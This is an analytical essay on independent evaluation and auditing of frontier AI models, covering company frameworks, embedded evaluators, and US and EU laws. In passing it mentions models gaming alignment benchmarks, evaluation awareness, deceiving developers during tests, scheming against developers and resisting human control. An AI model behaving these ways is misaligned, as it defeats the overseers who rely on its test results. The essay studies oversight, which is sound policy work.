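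The frameworks do little to make internal testing more independent either. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail. Shevlane and colleagues suggested a separate internal evaluation team, which would need that sort of structure to resist commercial pressure.

These scores are for written commitments, and a company's practice may be better or worse. The Anthropic framework that Stelling and colleagues scored dates from May 2025, well before the company gave METR's staff access to its internal work. Companies can also withdraw voluntary commitments. In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards. By August it had removed that commitment, stating only that it "may" show outside teams unredacted versions of its publications.

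### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

Access and a right to publish achieve little if the company can ignore the result. In November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors published the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which tries to measure how often companies do so.

Casper and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, containing 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, judged by the developers' own frameworks. They found that 179 of the 211 met the criteria they had set in advance for significant risk.

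The study found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Governments responded only slightly more often. The study found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had influenced policy, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

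The Belfer Center's 86% figure would count a company as not having responded even if it had fixed the fault quietly or without crediting the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that British and American government testers found before release and that developers then corrected. The Belfer Center figures therefore show that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company acted, not that companies ignored 86% of serious warnings. That lack of visibility is a serious failing in a system meant to provide accountability. A company could answer much of this criticism with fairly little effort by publishing a reply to every significant finding, even if only to disagree.

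### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both brought in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have such access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

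| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Four organisations |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each |
| Publication | No company veto | Assessors publish independently |
| Company's rights over reports | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR seems to have better terms than OpenAI's with its four evaluators. METR's staff can investigate more freely, and Anthropic has narrower power over their reports. OpenAI's evaluators, however, use different methods, so they are less likely to all miss the same problems. Anthropic also uses other evaluators, but they get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

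Some redaction is reasonable, since Shevlane and colleagues themselves warned that published results could help someone build a dangerous model. How much the limits matter depends on who defines "narrow" and "confidential", because a company with the final word could stretch either term. Delay is another risk because a critical report loses much of its value if it appears after the release it might have stopped. OpenAI can only request a delay, but an assessor who hopes to keep working with the company may find it awkward to refuse.

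Anthropic likened METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks. The comparison fits the staff's access but not the authority behind it. A bank examiner works for a public body, and the bank can neither choose nor dismiss its examiner. Anthropic chose METR, and both companies granted access voluntarily.

Embedding auditors in the company should still help with timing, because a test of the final version comes too late to prevent harm during training or internal use. Such a test may also mislead, since Shevlane and colleagues noted that results from the end of a long development process probably provide little information about the underlying model, especially after safety training. By then the company will often have planned a launch as well. Brundage and colleagues, including two researchers at Apollo Research, want audits to cover models that a company uses only internally. An embedded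 auditor is much better placed to examine those models.

Outside commentators were unsure whether the new arrangements would be enough. A week after Anthropic's announcement, Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, on the law and policy site *Just Security*, whether the company's approach would create meaningful oversight. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) had already raised the related question of how to make sure such access produces useful results. Six people with staff passes can read a great deal, but they also need enough time and computing power to run their own tests, and they have to publish enough of their reasoning for others to see how they reached their conclusions.

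### Dependence and shared staff

Evaluators can be criticised for depending on the laboratories they assess and sharing staff with them, and that description is largely accurate. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators rely on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. An evaluator who embarrasses a company may not get early access to its next model, and evaluators can understand this without an explicit threat.

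People also move between AI developers and independent auditors. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2023 paper while at the Alignment Research Center, had led alignment research at OpenAI. The Center's evaluations team tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release, and later became METR. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI until 2024.

Research on auditing comes from much the same group of people. *Frontier AI Auditing* has among its co-authors a lead writer of the California report, the first author of the Belfer Center study, two of the SaferAI researchers who scored the frameworks, and staff from three of OpenAI's four assessors. These works broadly support the view that companies need more outside scrutiny, but they do not independently confirm one another.

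The usual defence of developers testing their own models is that expertise is scarce. Many of the people who know how to bring out a model's hidden abilities learned it by building models. An auditor who has never tried to elicit a dangerous capability would be easier to fool, because a safety report can look convincing without that experience. Some overlap between developers and auditors therefore seems unavoidable for now.

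Brundage and colleagues propose managing the conflicts through disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving between companies and auditors. They also recommend exploring ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Because the field is so small, cooling-off periods would noticeably reduce the number of experts available to test models.

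The shortage of experts justifies auditors and developers sharing backgrounds, but it doesn't justify letting the company decide which auditors get access, since a third party could assign the same few experts. Taking that decision away from the company would probably require a public authority or a law.

### Auditing without agreed measurements

Even fully independent auditors with full access would need a standard to measure against. Financial auditors can check a company's accounts because accountants have largely agreed on what the accounts should contain. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no comparable standard for the risk of losing control of advanced AI systems.

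Cotra was responding to a surge of interest in having third parties verify commitments to slow AI development, evaluate safety cases and audit compliance with safety policies. Cotra thinks these roles are valuable but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies do not make structured, standardised claims about safety that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them, and evaluation awareness adds to that doubt.

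Brundage and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that auditing needs a meaningful set of standards to audit against. But the objection applies to some checks less than others. An auditor can already find out how much computing power a company used, whether it ran the tests its framework requires, and who can access the model's weights. These checks are worth having, particularly where a company might be tempted to cut corners. However, a company could pass all of them and still have a model that would resist human control, the possibility that most concerns Cotra.

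Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement, so others must be able to see the evidence about risk. Embedded evaluation may limit this openness. Companies give evaluators deep access partly because they can keep sensitive details out of the published report, and other researchers may need some of those details to design a better test.

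## Whether evaluation is enough without binding rules

Cotra wants open evidence about a model's risks, which would let outsiders form their own view of the model but would not oblige anyone to act. Suppose tests find that the hypothetical model Heron can carry out serious cyberattacks, and the company has promised in its safety framework not to release such a model without certain safeguards. Unless there is binding regulation, the company faces no legal penalty for breaking that promise.

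Many critics think evaluation will achieve little without such regulation. Their argument has three premises:

1. A test result reduces risk only if someone acts on it, for instance by delaying a release, fixing the model or tightening security.
2. Acting takes time and money, and a developer that holds back may lose ground to competitors that don't.
3. No law makes developers act on bad results.

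If all three claims are true, better tests will mostly document risks rather than reduce them. It is hard to dispute that someone has to act, but it need not be the developer. A bank, for example, can repair its software once it learns what new models can do to it. Competition does put pressure on companies, but they sometimes resist it. The claim about the law was broadly right in 2023 but is now only partly right.

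The argument applies to the voluntary testing that developed after the 2023 paper. The Belfer Center study found that this testing had almost never led to binding government action. The argument does not refute the paper, which suggested mandatory audits and regulation of deployment.

### The case against evaluation organisations

Gabriel Alfour advises ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026), Alfour complained that most AI policy organisations act as if persuasion were the main obstacle, when most policymakers and members of the public have never heard of the risk of extinction. In another essay, Alfour argued that evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research do more harm than good.

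Apollo's published account of how its work could reduce risk assumes that regulations require independent audits and require action after a worrying result. Alfour replied that no such regulations exist, and knew of no case in which an outside evaluation had forced a company to block, postpone or restrict a model. On this view, finding dangerous capabilities is of little use until the law forbids them, and the search takes money and people away from the campaign for such a law.

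Alfour also thinks evaluation puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because companies carry on unless outsiders can demonstrate a danger. Leading experts have warned of extinction and disagree widely about how likely it is, so Alfour wants companies to prove their research is safe before they continue. Evaluators can't provide that proof, since tests cannot set an upper bound on what a model can do.

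Several readers replied that laws do exist, citing the EU's AI Act and statutes in California, New York, Texas and South Korea. Their reply corrects Alfour's wording but only partly answers the complaint, because a law about AI does not necessarily require anyone to act on test results.

A better reply is that legislators find it hard to pass a rule that nobody knows how to carry out. If competent evaluators already exist, a law can require companies to work with them. Legislators could instead set up an agency with broad powers and let it settle the details, but that takes more political will.

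Alfour gives little evidence that evaluation has drawn effort away from regulation, and some evaluators work on both. For example, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing California's law, has a co-author from Transluce, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. However, that law is much milder than the ban Alfour wants.

One respondent defended the present burden of proof by arguing that, in common-law countries, the public has to persuade legislators before any new duty exists. This is true, but Alfour is asking what the duty should be once legislators are persuaded. The respondent's own example, American drug regulation, suggests that Alfour's demand is feasible. Since 1938 manufacturers have had to show that a new drug is safe, and since 1962 that it works. Congress passed each requirement only after a drug had done terrible harm.

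### Getting used to alarming results

Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, supports evaluation as a basis for policy but thinks that more of it could make things worse if nobody acts on the results. When Leicht was writing, soon after OpenAI released o1, companies were releasing new models despite publishing worrying findings about them, and evaluators rarely recommended for or against release.

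Leicht believes the evaluators' findings only show where the technology is heading. If they showed serious danger, the releases would be a scandal and evaluators should be demanding that they stop. Leicht therefore considers the releases acceptable, but thinks the dramatic publicity gives people a reason to discount later warnings. Opponents of regulation could point out that evaluators worried about o1, that OpenAI released it anyway and that nothing terrible happened.

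As a remedy, Leicht proposes that each evaluation lead to a clear recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to release without limits. It should also be clear whether the concern is about the current model or future ones. Someone other than the evaluator could make the recommendation. Clear recommendations would take little effort and would let people check later whether anyone had really raised a false alarm.

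The worry is plausible, but it is a prediction, and Leicht has no data on whether regulators or the public have become harder to alarm. In 2026, an alarming result did change a release.

### Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding them.

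On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

No law required the restriction. California's statute was already in force, but it would have allowed a general release in April as long as Anthropic followed its own framework and published its assessments. The European Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's duties for such models. So a developer under heavy competitive pressure did act on evidence of a dangerous capability, which disproves the claim that companies never will.

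The June release was consistent with the gradual widening of access that Shevlane and his co-authors had recommended, and the two months of restricted access before it gave defenders a head start. But Anthropic alone decided how dangerous the model was, who could use it and when the safeguards were good enough. If it had ended the restriction after a week, nobody outside the company could have stopped it.

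Restraint was probably also easier here than it would be in other cases. Project Glasswing gave large organisations a reason to work with Anthropic, and a model that finds flaws is useful to the people who repair them. A model that no safeguard could make safe would bring no such benefits, and Anthropic would have to shelve it while its competitors carried on. The Mythos case gives little evidence about what a company would do then, and none about what a less cautious company would do.

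### How developers have rewritten their promises

In 2025 and 2026, developers made their safety frameworks stricter in some ways and looser in others. Google's "tracked" levels and Anthropic's decision to let in METR's staff make it more likely that someone will notice a dangerous model.

AI companies weakened their promises about what they would do after evaluations. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google's framework allows something similar, and xAI dropped its promise of outside testing. In early 2026 Anthropic revised its policy and removed what many readers had understood as a commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell behind.

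Anthropic reasoned that if one developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers may set the pace. That may be right, and it is what one would expect given the premise about competition. It is also a good reason for a law, since a legal duty would bind the competitors too.

### What four laws require

The table compares the EU AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models with three American state laws.

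| Law | Testing | Publication of results | Outside audit | Bar on release after a bad result | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Required, including adversarial testing | Not required, but regulators can demand them | Not required, but the Commission can test a model | Not automatic, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
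| California SB 53 | As the developer's framework provides | Summaries | No | No | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As the developer's framework provides | Summaries | No | No | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As the developer's framework provides | Summaries | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 | No | 1 January 2027; some duties from 2028 |

The EU has the strongest powers. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them and to reduce the risks they find. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Otherwise the Act largely leaves providers to evaluate their own models, as an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out. The Act's code of practice calls for outside evaluators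 in many cases, but companies choose whether to sign it.

The state laws rely on companies' own promises. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the main duties under SB 53 as publishing a framework, being more open about thresholds for catastrophic risk and reporting certain safety incidents. New York and Illinois followed this model. In all three states, the main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This threshold is far below the scale of the extreme risks in the 2023 paper.

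The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework, which makes the developer's published commitments legally binding. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a developer breaks its own framework.

But the company still decides what to promise. It can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the threat of a fine gives it a reason to promise less. Under such a law, a lawyer would recommend edits like xAI's switch from a commitment to a "may". The fines are also small. A company with $10 billion in revenue would risk at most 0.01% of it for a first violation in New York, compared with 3% in the EU.

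Two other details limit the effect of a bad test result in New York. A developer may publish its risk assessment when it releases the model, which leaves outsiders no time to object beforehand. If a model deceives its developer during a test designed to provoke deception, the developer does not have to report this to the state as a safety incident. The exemption is sensible, since companies might otherwise avoid running such tests, but it means the state may not learn of an alarming result until the model is already on sale.

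Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that Illinois was the first state to require independent audits. The law's maximum fines are the same as New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, sets out how the audits would work. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. However, the company chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could comply fully and still release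 a dangerous model.

Legislators in California and New York had voted for more than this. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. An analysis for the California Legislature describes SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025, but the amended act does not include it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor negotiated the amended act with lawmakers and signed it in March 2026.

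This history counts against Alfour's claim that evaluation crowded out the campaign for regulation. In both states, the legislature passed a bar on release, but the governor blocked it. More campaigners might have changed the outcome, but the immediate obstacle was political opposition.

### The case against stricter mandates

The opponents' reasons deserve an answer because a law that barred release above a certain score would need a test good enough to justify it, and few such tests exist. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) argues that the field still needs tests that reflect real-world use, repeated refinement of its measurements and well-funded institutions. A poor test could block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one, and companies could then cite the approval in their defence.

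Even a sound test may not settle where the threshold should be. Leicht gives the example of a rule against deploying models that scheme (covertly work against their developers). Safety advocates would say a model had crossed the threshold once a tester got it to scheme. Critics of regulation would answer that the tester had set up an artificial situation and practically asked the model to scheme.

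Legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, but they leave people exposed if they wait. *Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma, because the law makes companies produce evidence that later laws can use. The paper also says SB 53 should not be the final law on the subject. This is a reasonable defence of a first step, but it weakens each year that legislators collect the evidence without using it.

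Companies may also comply with rules in form but not in substance. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, who found that corporate routines can filter out the information about risk that a regulator wants. Staff fit a new duty into existing procedures and produce the required document without asking difficult questions. Some researchers call AI evaluations under current frameworks "safetywashing" for similar reasons. The essay concludes that rules should involve more people from outside the companies and consider the setting in which people use a model as well as the model itself.

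A strict rule could even make the tests worse. If a bad result blocks a release, a company that controls its own testing has a reason to test less thoroughly. It could use weak prompts, stop after a few hours and truthfully report that it found nothing.

These objections are much more persuasive against a fixed pass mark than against binding rules in general. A law could require companies to publish their results some weeks before release, or to answer every significant finding in writing. Neither duty requires a perfect test. A regulator with the power to delay a release could also weigh several kinds of evidence, as the Commission now can, although it would need expert staff to do this well.

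### Requiring developers to defend their tests

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, proposed a rule to address half-hearted testing. Developers would have to publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and outside experts would review the justifications. Regulators could halt development, and some deployments, if the tests revealed too much danger or the justifications were inadequate.

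If Heron failed its hacking tests, for example, the company would have to defend at least three assumptions:

- **Threats:** it has considered every important way that Heron could cause harm.
- **Tasks:** a model that fails the test tasks could not succeed at a real attack by some other route.
- **Elicitation:** its staff brought out Heron's abilities at least as well as an attacker could.

An afternoon of weak prompts would fail on elicitation, so the company would gain nothing from a careless test.

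The company would also have to justify relying on early warning signs to forecast the abilities of Heron's successor. Barnett and Thiergart accept that some skills probably come in a fixed order. For example, a model will likely manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But they know of no rigorous way to show such an order for dangerous capabilities in general.

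Their rule would give Alfour much of the reversed burden of proof he wants, and it is far stricter than it first appears. They want development of high-risk systems to stop unless the assumptions very probably hold. They think a company might be able to justify its assumptions about human misuse, but they see no current way to justify the assumptions about tasks and elicitation for a model that acts on its own. Applied today, the rule would come close to a moratorium on the most capable models, and legislators would have to debate it as a moratorium.

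Legislators could adopt the duty to declare assumptions without the duty to halt. None of the three state laws requires such a list, and a company that already publishes a summary of its tests could add one with little extra work. Regulators and outside researchers would then know which assumptions a company relied on when it judged a model safe enough to release.
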